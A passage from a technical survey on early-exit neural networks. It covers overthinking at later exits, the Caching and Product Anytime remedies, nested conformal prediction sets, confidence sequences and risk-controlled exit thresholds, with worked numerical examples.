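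*Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) introduced the term "overthinking" for a network that continues after an early exit has produced the right answer. The extra layers always waste computation, and sometimes they replace the right answer with a wrong one. Most later work, and the rest of this section, uses the term for the second, destructive effect.

They added six heads to each of four convolutional networks and counted how many images at least one head classified correctly. For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, at least one head was right on 75% of images and the final head on 59%, a gap of 16 points. More generally, they report gaps of about 4 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on Tiny ImageNet. Up to half of a network's final errors were on images that an earlier head had classified correctly. Some of the gap must be luck,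 because seven predictions have more chances to be right than one, but a random guess among 200 classes is right only 0.5% of the time.

Kaya and colleagues suggest that later layers pick up fine details that can be misleading. In one photograph, the first exit recognised a banana from its general shape, but the final head predicted "ice cream". A map of the parts of the image that most influenced the final head highlighted details such as the banana's exposed top. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a small number of selected images.

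The right answers that later disappeared had an average confidence of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other right answers, so a confidence threshold tends to miss them. But users can look at disagreement between the exits for signs that the final answer is wrong. Kaya and colleagues measured this disagreement by adding up the differences between the final probabilities and those at each earlier exit. With VGG-16, 24% of the wrong final answers had higher confidence than the average right one, whereas only 5.5% had less disagreement than the average right one. The whole network has to run before this score can be calculated, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

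MSDNet also overthinks, although its design protects the late exits from the early ones. Jazbec and colleagues found that both its accuracy and the average probability of the true class rose at every exit on CIFAR-100, so it had marginal monotonicity by both measures. But for single images, the probability of the true class could rise and fall sharply. For one image, it was about 75% at the second exit, near zero at the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and near zero again at the last.

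For about 25% of the test images, the predicted probability of the true class fell by at least 0.5 between one exit and a later one. The network classified about 30% of the images correctly at one exit and incorrectly at a later one, though some of these were correct again at the last exit.

Language models show the same pattern. *Think-at-Hard* (Fu, You and colleagues, 2025) studied a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces each token and so could exit after any pass. A second pass corrected 8.7% of the token predictions but turned 2.1% from right to wrong, raising accuracy from 73.1% to 79.7%. A perfect rule that ran the second pass only where the first was wrong would have reached 81.8%.

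Misleading examples in the input can make overthinking worse. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues gave Llama models worked examples with incorrect labels before asking a question. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and then dropped, so stopping early often gave better answers than running the full model.

Training also affects whether a network keeps an answer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trained small looped transformers to follow a table of rules through 32 steps. Models trained only on the answer to the last step were always right after 32 loops, but only 22% of the time after 64. Models trained on the answer to a randomly chosen step were right 99.8% of the time after 64 loops. These models finished early steps well before the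 loop at which their answers were checked in training, so they had to learn to keep those answers. The task was artificial, and the models were run for more loops than in training, whereas an ordinary multi-exit network is trained at every exit it uses.

### Keeping the most confident answer

Jazbec and colleagues propose two remedies that can be applied to a trained network without retraining it. The simpler one, Caching Anytime, returns the most confident prediction from the exits evaluated so far. If three successive exits predict "fox" with confidence 0.6, "dog" with 0.5 and "wolf" with 0.7, the network returns "fox", "fox" and "wolf". Kaya and colleagues had already used a similar rule as a fallback, returning the most confident prediction when no exit reached the threshold.

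Caching guarantees that the confidence of the returned answer never falls, but the answer can still change from right to wrong. A more confident wrong answer easily replaces a right one with a confidence of 0.3. An overconfident early mistake can also block a correct answer from a later exit.

### Multiplying the exits

The other remedy, Product Anytime, combines all the exits so far. It comes from an idealised version in which each exit casts a vote of 1 for every label whose logit is above a threshold b, and 0 for the others. The network multiplies each label's votes and divides by the total:

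pₘ(y | x) = (1/Zₘ) · Πᵢ [fᵢ(y) > b], with i running from 1 to m

Here fᵢ(y) is the logit of label y at exit i, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A single 0 makes the product zero, so a label ruled out at one exit stays ruled out at all later exits.

This guarantees conditional monotonicity for every label that survives to the last exit. Such a label has a product of 1 at each exit, so its probability is 1/Zₘ, where Zₘ is the number of labels remaining at exit m. Since no label can return, Zₘ never increases, and the probability never decreases. If ten labels remain at the first exit, four at the second and two at the third, a surviving label's probability goes from 0.10 to 0.25 to 0.50.

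The guarantee doesn't help if an exit rejects the true label, because that label's probability then stays at zero for all later exits. Hard votes also give all remaining labels the same probability, so the prediction is a random pick among them. Many labels remain at early exits, so accuracy falls considerably there.

The practical version therefore uses the size of each positive logit instead of a plain vote:

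pₘ(y | x) = (1/Zₘ) · Πᵢ max(fᵢ(y), 0)^wᵢ, with wᵢ = i/M

The weights increase with depth because later exits are usually better. With two exits, the weights are 0.5 and 1. The table shows an example with three labels and a threshold of zero for the hard votes.

| | Label A | Label B | Label C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits at exit 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Logits at exit 2 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Hard votes, probabilities at exit 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
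| Hard votes, probabilities at exit 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Product Anytime, probabilities at exit 1 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Product Anytime, probabilities at exit 2 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 |

At exit 1, the square roots of the logits are 2, 1.73 and 1, and Product Anytime divides each by their sum, 4.73. At exit 2, it multiplies these roots by 5, 0 and 2 to get 10, 0 and 2, then divides each product by their sum, 12, to give the last row.

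Label C shows why the practical version, Product Anytime, loses the guarantee. Neither exit rules out C, and with hard votes its probability rises from 0.33 to 0.50. With Product Anytime, its probability falls from 0.21 to 0.17 because label A gains more from the second exit, so the prediction gets worse if C is the true label.

A developer can balance monotonicity against accuracy by capping the logits. A very low cap treats all positive logits almost alike, as hard votes do, while a high cap leaves them nearly unchanged. On CIFAR-10, lower caps made the predictions more monotone and less accurate. If the exits together rule out every label, the network returns the current exit's ordinary softmax prediction.

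### What the two remedies achieve

Jazbec and colleagues tested both remedies on MSDNet, on two versions of it with improved training, and on the Dynamic Vision Transformer. Neither reduced accuracy much in any of them. Product Anytime was usually slightly more accurate than caching, and it improved MSDNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100.

The table divides the test images into three groups, based on MSDNet's answers at all its exits. The last column contains the images that the network got right from some exit onward.

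| Data | Method | Right, then wrong | Never right | Right and kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSDNet | 8.2% | 3.6% | 88.2% |
| | Product Anytime | 3.8% | 4.6% | 91.6% |
| | Caching Anytime | 2.2% | 5.5% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | MSDNet | 29.2% | 12.6% | 58.2% |
| | Product Anytime | 12.8% | 16.4% | 70.8% |
| | Caching Anytime | 9.2% | 18.6% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | MSDNet | 15.1% | 20.4% | 64.5% |
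| | Product Anytime | 6.5% | 24.1% | 69.4% |
| | Caching Anytime | 5.5% | 25.6% | 68.9% |

On CIFAR-100, Product Anytime reduced the share of images that lost a right answer from about 30% to 13%. Part of this drop is not a real improvement, because the share of images that the network never got right grew from 12.6% to 16.4%, and those images have no right answer to lose. But the share of right answers that the network kept also rose by more than 12 points. Caching lost the fewest right answers on every data set, but it also left the most images without a right answer.

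The gain at the last exit is smaller than it may appear from these figures. Jazbec and colleagues compared the final exit with a perfect rule that stops at the first exit with the right answer. Both remedies narrowed the gap, mostly by making the perfect rule perform worse, though the final exit also improved.

Product Anytime did best when the measure was the probability of the true class. On ImageNet, this probability never fell by more than 0.01 for any test image in the three networks reported. Yet MSDNet with Product Anytime went from a right answer to a wrong one on 6.5% of those images. This can happen even when the true label's probability rises, because another label's can rise more. For example, the true label might go from 0.30 to 0.35 while another goes from 0.25 to 0.60. The method's probabilities also start very low when there are 1,000 classes, so they have little room to fall.

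Averaging or multiplying the exits' softmax probabilities is simpler but improved monotonicity much less than Product Anytime did, probably because softmax never gives a label a probability of exactly zero, so later exits can raise its probability again. Temperature scaling, the Laplace approximation and averaging five separately trained networks all improved calibration on CIFAR-100 and made predictions somewhat more monotone. Even combined with caching, these methods did not match Product Anytime on the probability of the true class.

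The benefits don't carry over well to budgeted batch classification, where confidence determines which images stop early. The original MSDNet was more accurate than Product Anytime at most budgets. On the two CIFAR data sets, MSDNet's accuracy began to fall at the largest budgets, while Product Anytime's kept rising and overtook it. Jazbec and colleagues recommend turning Product Anytime on only for anytime prediction.

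### Text and tasks with few classes

Jazbec and colleagues also applied the remedies to Schwartz and colleagues' early-exit BERT model. The model classified film reviews into two classes, sentence pairs into three and news articles into four. With so few classes, the product can easily leave none, so they added a small constant to each logit before removing the negative ones.

Accuracy stayed close to that of the original model. At least one of the two remedies improved monotonicity on each task, but the gains were much smaller than for images, and Product Anytime brought no consistent improvement on the film reviews. Jazbec and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the number of classes rather than the change from images to text. Their image results support this, since small violations remained on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. With two labels, rejecting one settles the answer, so the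 method can't narrow the choice gradually. Jazbec and colleagues recommend caching for tasks with fewer than five classes.

For regression, they replace votes with intervals and keep only the overlap of the intervals from all exits so far. If the first exit gives 10 to 20 and the second gives 14 to 26, the result is 14 to 20. The interval can only shrink, as in nested sets, but if the true value is 22, the first exit has already excluded it. They showed this only on a simple one-dimensional problem.

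### Is low confidence at an early exit a fault?

Product Anytime makes the early exits much less confident. For logits of 4, 3 and 1, softmax gives the first label a probability of 0.71, but Product Anytime gives it only 0.36 at the first of seven exits, where the weight is 1/7. The early exits are therefore underconfident and have a much higher ECE than in the original MSDNet.

Jazbec and colleagues see an advantage in this pattern, because an early answer should come with more uncertainty. They call the gradual decline in uncertainty with depth "anytime uncertainty". They measured it with prediction sets, choosing the cut-off for each exit on held-out images. On CIFAR-100, the average set with Product Anytime shrank from about 11 labels at the first exit to about 4 at the last. With the original MSDNet or caching, the averages stayed between 7.5 and 11. With Product Anytime, the set for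 a single image also grew less often from one exit to the next.

They argue that a high ECE matters little in anytime prediction, because confidence does not determine when the computation stops. But the person or system that receives the answer may still need to decide whether to act on it. A confidence of 0.36 is misleading if answers given with that confidence are right 70% of the time.

In a calibrated network, confidence already reflects the lower accuracy of early exits. If the first exit is right on 60% of images and the last on 75%, average confidence rises from 60% to 75%. If an exit's confidence is lower than its accuracy, the reported probability is wrong, however sensible it may be to express more doubt early on. Jazbec and colleagues themselves advise against using the early confidences to measure uncertainty and recommend using the size of the prediction set instead.

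The early confidences can still be useful for ranking answers. In a test that sent the 0.5% least confident images to a perfect expert, Product Anytime's disadvantage disappeared. A developer could therefore keep Product Anytime's answers and show users the accuracy measured on held-out data at each confidence level. Mofakhami and colleagues do this for ordinary exits, but Jazbec and colleagues did not test it with Product Anytime.

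They did test two other ways to improve calibration:

- Using the product itself as the training objective for the last third of training closed most of the gap. On CIFAR-100, it even gave a lower ECE than the original MSDNet.
- Raising the threshold for a positive vote on images that the network seems likely to get right also reduced the ECE. A small model estimates this likelihood from the three largest logits at the first exit.

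Both made the network somewhat less accurate and less monotone than the version without retraining.

### Reusing earlier exits to save computation

Wołczyk, Wójcik and colleagues (2021), in *Zero Time Waste*, combined exits so that a network that stops early can use every prediction it has already computed. Their measure, hindsight improvability, takes the inputs an exit gets wrong and gives the share that at least one earlier exit got right. In a ResNet-56 with independent heads on Tiny ImageNet, it reached about 57%.

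Zero Time Waste leaves the backbone frozen and connects the heads in two ways. Each head receives the logits of the one before it, as in the method that Li and colleagues used for MSDNet. The network then multiplies the probabilities from all the exits so far:

qₘ(y) = (1/Zₘ) · bₘ(y) · Πⱼ pⱼ(y)^wₘⱼ, with j running from 1 to m

Training fits the weights w and a factor b for each class, separately at every exit. A very low probability from one exit lowers a product more than it lowers an average. If one exit gives "airplane" a probability of 0.9 and the next gives it 0.01, with "bird" as the only alternative, the plain average is 0.46, while a product with both weights at one half gives 0.23. A single overconfident exit is therefore less likely to end the computation.

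On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 using half its full computation reached 62.1% accuracy with Zero Time Waste and 57.2% with independent heads. With full computation, Zero Time Waste reached 70.7%, compared with 69.0% for independent heads and 68.4% for the original network. The gains were smaller for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, about 1 point at half the computation and 0.5 at full computation. They were larger when Wołczyk and colleagues reused that network for retinal scans and trained only new heads. There, Zero Time Waste reached 98.0% at half the computation, compared with 93.8% for independent heads and 94.6% for the original network. The last layers were trained on everyday photographs, so the earlier ones may have held useful information that the final head lacked.

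Zero Time Waste reduced hindsight improvability, especially at later exits, but did not eliminate it. Its softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so it lacks the kind of guarantee that hard votes provide. When Jazbec and colleagues added Product Anytime to it on CIFAR-100, the network lost far fewer correct answers, but its accuracy fell slightly.

Reusing early predictions can also preserve their mistakes. Wołczyk and colleagues show photographs of birds with grey silhouettes and sharp outlines against a blue sky. The early exits all predicted "airplane" with enough confidence to stop the network before the later layers could detect the features that identify a bird.

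## Can the exits give prediction sets that never take back what they ruled out?

A prediction set lists the labels that an exit has not ruled out. If each exit builds its set separately, a later set can bring back a label that an earlier one excluded. This is a problem if the earlier set has already guided a decision, such as a car keeping its speed because the set no longer contained "pedestrian". Nested sets avoid this because they never gain labels at later exits, which extends conditional monotonicity from single predictions to sets. However, if one exit wrongly excludes the correct label, no later exit can restore it.

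### Conformal prediction at one exit

Conformal prediction builds sets with guaranteed coverage from the outputs of any trained model, however badly calibrated. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version. It needs a moderate number of labelled examples, perhaps 500, that the network did not see in training, and it has three steps:

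1. Give each of the n held-out examples a score that is high when the exit does badly on the true label, such as one minus the probability of that label.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the accepted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new input, include every label whose score is no higher than that one.

With 99 held-out images and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th score is 0.92, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.08. An exit that gives "fox" 0.70, "dog" 0.15, "wolf" 0.09 and "cat" 0.06 therefore returns the first three.

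The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the held-out ones, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the true label. Poor probabilities make the sets larger but don't break the guarantee.

The simple score tends to give hard kinds of input too little coverage and easy ones too much. Adaptive prediction sets reduce this imbalance by using a score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. For regression, a head can predict a lower and an upper bound, and the held-out data then determine how far to move both. If the bounds are 14 and 26 degrees and the correction is 1.5, the interval runs from 12.5 to 27.5.

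### Labels that come back

The guarantee applies to each exit separately, so a later set can include a label that an earlier one excluded. Suppose three exits all use a cut-off of 0.08 and give "wolf" probabilities of 0.09, 0.03 and 0.20. The label is in the first set, missing from the second and back in the third. Jazbec and colleagues measure nestedness at each exit as the number of labels common to all the sets so far, divided by the number in the current set. If the three sets are {fox, dog, wolf}, {fox, dog} and {fox, wolf}, only "fox" is in all of them, so nestedness at the third exit is 1/2. Perfectly nested sets have a value of 1 at every exit.

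A developer could force the sets to be nested by keeping only the labels that every exit so far has included. But this intersection loses the true label if any exit misses it. The exits may miss it on different inputs, as in the worst case Habib and Shihab constructed, so five exits with 95% coverage each guarantee only 75% together. If the misses were independent, coverage would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It would stay at 95% only if all the exits missed the true label on the same inputs.

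### A stricter level at each exit

The simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of exits. If each of five sets has 99% coverage, their intersection has at least 95%. The sets are nested and the guarantee is exact.

The correction makes the sets larger. It allows for the worst case, but an image that is hard for one exit is often hard for the others too, so the sets cover more than they need to. When Habib and Shihab applied the correction to BERT and the smaller DistilBERT with a target of 90%, the returned sets had an average coverage of 95.4%.

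The correction also needs more held-out data. In the example with 99 images, the cut-off for 99% coverage is the 99th score, which comes from the worst image. With six exits, k rises to 100, but there are only 99 scores, so every prediction set has to include every label. This happens whenever the number of exits exceeds α(n + 1).

*Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar correction to a chain of separate models. Models that need little compute remove unlikely candidates, such as Wikipedia articles with no bearing on a claim, and more accurate models run only on the rest. Each model gives a candidate a p-value, roughly the share of held-out examples whose true answer scored at least as badly. With three models, a coverage target of 90% and the Bonferroni correction, the cascade permanently removes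 a candidate once any of its p-values is 3.3% or less.

### Confidence sequences

Statisticians face a similar problem when data arrive over time. Suppose a company compares two versions of a web page and computes a 95% confidence interval for the difference every day. Each interval is valid if the company chose that day in advance, but the chance that at least one interval misses the true difference grows as the days pass. An anytime-valid confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. Intersecting these intervals keeps the 95% coverage, because whenever the true value is in all of them, it is also in their intersection.

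The construction tracks a quantity R for every possible value, starting at 1. For the true value, R is a non-negative martingale, which means that it never becomes negative and its expected next value always equals its current one. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar, plays only fair games and cannot borrow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that R ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, a statistician can therefore exclude every value whose R exceeds 20 and have at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true one.

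Jazbec and colleagues apply this idea to multi-exit networks. A network has only one input to work with at test time, so there is no stream of data, and they use the weights of the successive heads as the stream instead. Each head has a distribution over its possible weights, and the method draws one set of weights W from it at each exit. For every label y it then computes

Rₜ(y) = Πₗ pₗ(y | x) / p(y | x, Wₗ), with l running from 1 to t

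The numerator is the probability of y averaged over all plausible weights, and the denominator is its probability under the weights drawn. The set at exit t contains the labels y for which Rₜ(y) is at most 1/α.

At α = 0.05, the cut-off is 20. A label with a ratio of 2 at the first exit stays in the set. A ratio of 20 at the second exit, for example from an average probability of 0.20 and a drawn probability of 0.01, raises the product to 40, and the label drops out. A ratio of 0.25 at the third exit would lower the product to 10, but the label stays out because the method also intersects each set with the earlier ones.

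### The missing label

R is a martingale for the true label only if the weights come from a distribution that already accounts for the new input and its true label. Suppose, for example, that two settings of the weights are equally plausible after training and give the true label probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the first setting and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the second. Once the true label is known, the first setting is four times as plausible as the second, so the expected ratio is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1, as a martingale requires. If there is only one other label, its expected ratio is about 2.1, so that label tends to drop out within a few exits.

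But the true label is what the network is trying to predict. Jazbec and colleagues remove this circularity by drawing the weights from the distribution based on the training data alone. In the example, each setting then comes up half the time, and both labels have an expected ratio of 1.56. The true label is now as likely to drop out as the false one. The substitution matters much less when one more example would hardly change the weights. For example, if the two settings gave the true label probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, its expected ratio would be 1.0004.

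The practical method therefore lacks the exact guarantee. Jazbec and colleagues show that the chance of losing the true label by exit t is at most

α + √(1 − exp(−Σₗ KLₗ))

KLₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence at exit l, measures how far the distribution of the weights would move if the new example were added to the training data. It is small when the training set is large and the new input resembles it, but even small divergences raise the upper bound quickly. With α = 0.05 and five exits, a divergence of 0.001 at each exit raises the bound from 5% to 12%, and a divergence of 0.01 raises it to 27%. Actual losses may be smaller.

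### Intervals from a Bayesian linear head

For regression, each head's variance is again the sum of a noise variance σ² and a weight variance v. The method can calculate the distribution of the weights exactly, whereas the Laplace approximation for classifiers only estimates it. The head at exit t multiplies the features hₜ(x) by its weights. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the weights also have a Gaussian distribution after training, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The prediction for a new input is then a bell curve with

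mean = hₜ(x)ᵀμ and variance = σ² + v, where v = hₜ(x)ᵀΣhₜ(x)

The weight variance v is large when few training inputs had similar features.

The logarithm of R is a parabola in y, so the network can solve a quadratic equation for the ends of the interval and need not test many values of y:

log Rₜ(y) = ay² + by + c

The interval consists of the values of y for which this parabola is at most log(1/α). The coefficient of y², a, is half the sum of 1/σ² − 1/(σ² + v) over the exits so far. Suppose the first exit predicts 20 degrees with σ² = 4 and v = 5, and the drawn weights also predict 20. At α = 0.05, the interval runs from 13 to 27 degrees, slightly wider than the ordinary 95% interval of 14 to 26. If the second exit gives the same values, a doubles and the interval shrinks to about 15 to 25.

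Oddly, the formula gives a narrower interval when the head's prediction is less certain. If v is only 1, the parabola is flatter and the first interval runs from about 9 to 31 degrees, compared with about 14 to 26 if v is 32. But with the larger v, the predictions from randomly drawn weights scatter much more widely, with a standard deviation of 5.7 degrees instead of 1, so the narrow interval is more likely to be in the wrong place.

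For this kind of head, the divergence in the coverage bound also has an exact formula:

KL = ½ [ log(σ²/(σ² + v)) + (1/σ² − 1/(σ² + v)) r² + v/σ² ]

Here r is the difference between the true value and the mean prediction. The paper prints the middle term with the opposite sign, which would make the divergence negative for large errors. In the example with σ² = 4 and v = 5, the divergence is 0.22 even when the prediction is exactly right, and the bound allows a miss almost half the time after a single exit. A user cannot calculate r without the true value, but v doesn't depend on the true value. Jazbec and colleagues therefore suggest treating a high v as a warning that the interval may be unreliable.

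### Sets from a Dirichlet distribution

The same calculation has no exact solution for a softmax classifier. Jazbec and colleagues instead place a Dirichlet distribution directly over the class probabilities. Each draw from this distribution is a list of class probabilities that add up to one. The distribution has one positive number for each class, called a concentration. A class's average probability is its concentration divided by the sum of all the concentrations, and larger concentrations make the draws vary less around these averages.

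The method needs no retraining. It removes each exit's logits below a threshold of at least 1 and uses the rest as concentrations. With a threshold of 2, logits of 6, 3 and 1 become concentrations of 6 and 3, and the method drops the third class. The remaining two classes have average probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. If the random draw gives them 0.8 and 0.2, dividing the averages by the drawn values gives ratios of 0.83 and 1.67, which the method multiplies into the products from earlier exits.

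Each exit uses the highest threshold at which the sets still contain the true label for about 95% of the held-out images. These classifiers' coverage therefore depends on labelled held-out data as well as on the theory of confidence sequences. The threshold also excludes labels permanently, much like the hard votes behind Product Anytime.

### What the experiments found

The first tests used two artificial regression problems with 900 points each and a small network with 15 exits. Ordinary Bayesian intervals, two standard deviations either side of the mean, became less nested with depth. Intersecting them made them nested but reduced coverage as more exits ran. The confidence sequences were perfectly nested and kept high coverage, but were wider at the first few exits.

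Jazbec and colleagues also tried to narrow those early intervals by using more random draws. When they multiplied the ratios from several draws at each exit, coverage fell much faster, probably because every extra draw relies on the same approximation. Coverage held up better when they ran several sequences in parallel, each with one draw per exit, and intersected their intervals. They used ten such sequences in the artificial problems.

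The sentence-similarity experiment used a 24-layer ALBERT with a head on every layer, tested on STS-B and SICK, another set of sentence pairs. The baselines were the Bayesian intervals and conformal intervals from heads that predict an upper and a lower bound. As before, neither kind of baseline interval was nested, and intersecting them reduced coverage far more than it did for the confidence sequences. The confidence sequences again had the widest intervals.

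Every method had lower coverage on STS-B than on the artificial problems. Parallel sequences made coverage fall faster, so Jazbec and colleagues used only one sequence. They also had to fit the Bayesian heads on the development set, because fitting them on the training set made the noise estimate too low and coverage fell quickly. They attribute this to differences between the training, development and test sentences, but ordinary overfitting to the training set could also make the noise estimate too low.

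The image tests used MSDNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and held out a fifth of the test images to set the thresholds. The baselines were Bayesian sets and a variant of adaptive prediction sets. Intersecting the conformal sets lowered their coverage below the guaranteed level. The confidence sequences kept high coverage and were perfectly nested, but their sets were up to about twice as large as the baselines'. Jazbec and colleagues did not include conformal sets at a stricter level in these comparisons, although those are nested after intersection and have an exact guarantee.

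### Empty sets and misleadingly narrow ones

When a confidence sequence excludes every possible answer, the network stops and labels the input as unlike its training data. In the artificial regression problems, the intervals became empty within a few exits for inputs far outside the range of the training points. This can happen because, far from the training data, v in the formula is large and the drawn weights give very different predictions at successive exits, so a value that fits one exit no longer fits the next.

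The warning can come too late for a user who needs an early answer. The set may become very small before it becomes empty, and a small set normally means high confidence.

One of the artificial problems also had few training points in a region between well-sampled areas. The intervals there should have been wider than in the well-sampled areas, because the network had less data to learn from, but they were narrower and did not become empty. Moderate values of v would produce this result, because they make the parabola steeper without scattering the predictions enough to rule out every answer. The average v was higher in this region than in the well-sampled areas, so a user could have taken it as a warning, but Jazbec and colleagues don't propose a cut-off for it.

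### One cut-off for the whole path

In October 2026, Habib and Shihab published a method that gives nested sets with an exact guarantee and does not need a stricter level at each exit. It applies conformal prediction once, to the worst score that a label has received so far:

A_ℓ(x, y) = max rⱼ(x, y), with j running from 1 to ℓ

Here rⱼ is the score of label y at exit j. With their standard score, −log p, the worst score corresponds to the lowest probability, so the method works as follows:

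1. It runs every held-out example through all the exits and records the lowest probability that any of them gives to the true label.
2. It picks one cut-off from these values by the usual conformal rule. With 99 examples and α = 0.05, this is the fifth lowest.
3. For a new input, it keeps every label whose lowest probability so far is at least the cut-off.

If three successive exits give "wolf" probabilities of 0.09, 0.03 and 0.20, its lowest values so far at each exit are 0.09, 0.03 and 0.03. It stays in all three sets if the cut-off is 0.02, but if the cut-off is 0.05 it leaves at the second exit and cannot return.

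The last exit's set is an ordinary conformal set, so it contains the true label at least 95% of the time. Every earlier set contains the last one, so it also contains the true label whenever the last set does. Coverage holds wherever the computation stops, whether because of a deadline, a threshold or a busy server, as long as the stopping rule doesn't use the true label. This solves the problem that had reduced the coverage of Habib and Shihab's separately calibrated text classifiers to 81.4%. With the same heads, the new method reached 90.1%, against a target of 90%.

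A weak early head can make the method inefficient. If the first exit often gives the true label a probability below 1%, the shared cut-off has to fall below 1% at every exit, and all the sets grow. The increase was small in the text classifiers, whose final sets averaged 0.01 to 0.08 more labels than those of a method calibrated only on the last exit.

The recipe would also work for regression, with the size of each exit's error as the score, but Habib and Shihab tested only classifiers.

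### How the methods compare

Habib and Shihab compared their pathwise method with three others on the same heads: the stricter level, the confidence sequences, and a method from *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025). Choosing the smallest of several valid sets can destroy coverage, and this last method restores it by limiting how strongly the choice depends on the data. The version Habib and Shihab tested makes the choice partly random and gives each set a stricter error rate. This protects the coverage of the chosen set but does not make the sets nested.

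The table shows the average size of the returned sets on CIFAR-100, with a target coverage of 90%. The network is a vision transformer with 24 layers and a head on each. For the rows with four exits, Habib and Shihab used only four of its heads.

| Held-out images | Exits | Pathwise | Stricter level | Confidence sequence | Valid selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 3.02 | 3.36 | 3.21 | 3.10 |
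| 100 | 24 | 3.11 | 100 | 4.47 | 3.91 |
| 500 | 24 | 2.76 | 4.05 | 3.54 | 3.18 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 2.61 | 2.72 | 2.68 | 2.64 |
| 2,000 | 24 | 2.63 | 3.34 | 3.03 | 2.82 |

With few exits, all four methods give sets of similar size, and the stricter level is a reasonable choice because it is simple. Its sets grow with the number of exits, and with 100 held-out images and 24 exits they contain all 100 classes. The pathwise sets hardly grow, because the method picks only one cut-off however many exits there are. On ImageNet, with 24 exits and 1,000 held-out images, the pathwise sets had 7.9 labels on average, compared with 13.9 for the stricter level.

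The comparison may be unfair to the confidence sequences. Habib and Shihab subtract the threshold from each logit, so a class just above the threshold gets a concentration near zero, whereas Jazbec and colleagues kept all concentrations above one. The reported running time for valid selection is also puzzling. As Habib and Shihab describe it, the rule uses the set sizes at all the exits to choose one, which would require running the whole network. Yet they report that it took 65% of the full running time with 500 images and 24 exits.

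Because the pathwise guarantee holds for any stopping rule, a developer can change the rule later without new held-out data. With 500 held-out images, stopping at the first set with a single label took 68% of the full running time and gave sets of 1.94 labels on average. The average exceeds one because some inputs never reach a single label. Stopping at four labels took 57% of the time and gave 2.76 labels on average, and stopping at 16 took 52% and gave 5.48. Coverage stayed between 90.0% and 90.4%.

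### What 90% coverage means to a user

When prediction sets have 90% coverage, those with only one label can be right less often than that. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no question task, BERT's returned sets had 90.1% coverage, but 51% of them contained both answers and so could not be wrong. The other 49% contained a single answer, which was right only 80% of the time. A developer who shows users single answers should report the accuracy of those answers instead of the coverage.

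Coverage can also vary between groups of inputs. Habib and Shihab divided film reviews by difficulty and found that the sets for the hardest group contained the right label only 66.9% of the time. A separate cut-off for each group raised this to 80.5%. The hardest group had only 72 held-out examples, so its cut-off is imprecise.

A small held-out set is a risk even without such groups, because the guarantee holds on average over the held-out sets a developer might have collected. In repeated tests on MNLI, average coverage was close to 90% with either 100 or 1,500 held-out examples, but the lowest coverage from any single set was 84.1% with 100 examples and 88.8% with 1,500.

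Prediction sets were of little use for generating text. Habib and Shihab applied the pathwise method to three small language models, where each prediction set has to cover the next token and can include any token in the vocabulary. Coverage was close to 90%, but the average set contained between 7,162 and 9,620 tokens. At most 0.52% of the predictions left the network early.

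## Can an exit threshold come with a guarantee?

Conformal methods obtain their guarantee by returning a set instead of a single answer. With risk control, a developer can keep the single answers and their confidences unchanged, and choose the exit threshold so that stopping early reduces performance by no more than a stated amount. The developer runs held-out inputs through the whole network, calculates how much performance would have dropped at each candidate threshold, and picks the lowest threshold that passes a statistical check. The guarantee holds even when the confidences are poor, although the network then runs longer than necessary.

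### What to limit, and how firmly

The developer first has to decide what counts as a loss. Suppose an early-exit network and the full model give different answers on seven of 100 images. Only the full model is right on four of these, only the early exit is right on two, and both are wrong on one. The loss from stopping early is 4 − 2 = 2 points of accuracy when measured against the true labels, or 7% when measured against the full model's output. The second measure needs no labels and is stricter, because accuracy can never fall by more than the share of answers that change.

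The guarantee can also hold on average or, more strongly, with high probability. A guarantee on average limits the true loss averaged over all the held-out sets the developer might have drawn. If half of those sets lead to a threshold that loses 3% and half to one that loses 7%, the average is 5%, so a 5% limit holds. A guarantee with high probability requires that most held-out sets, say 90%, lead to a threshold within the limit, so it fails in this example, where only half do.

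### Agreement with the full model

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers*, guaranteed agreement with the full model on average. They froze a 24-layer ALBERT, trained a head on every layer, and gave each head a small extra network that estimates the chance that its answer matches the last layer's. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score would not give this chance, only the chance that the answer is correct. The extra network takes as input the head's features, the current and earlier answers, and, in classification, the largest probability and the gap between the two largest.

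A single threshold for all exits then comes from unlabelled held-out inputs:

1. Run each input through all the layers and find the exits that disagree with the last one.
2. Record the highest score that any of these disagreeing exits received. Drop the input if every exit agrees.
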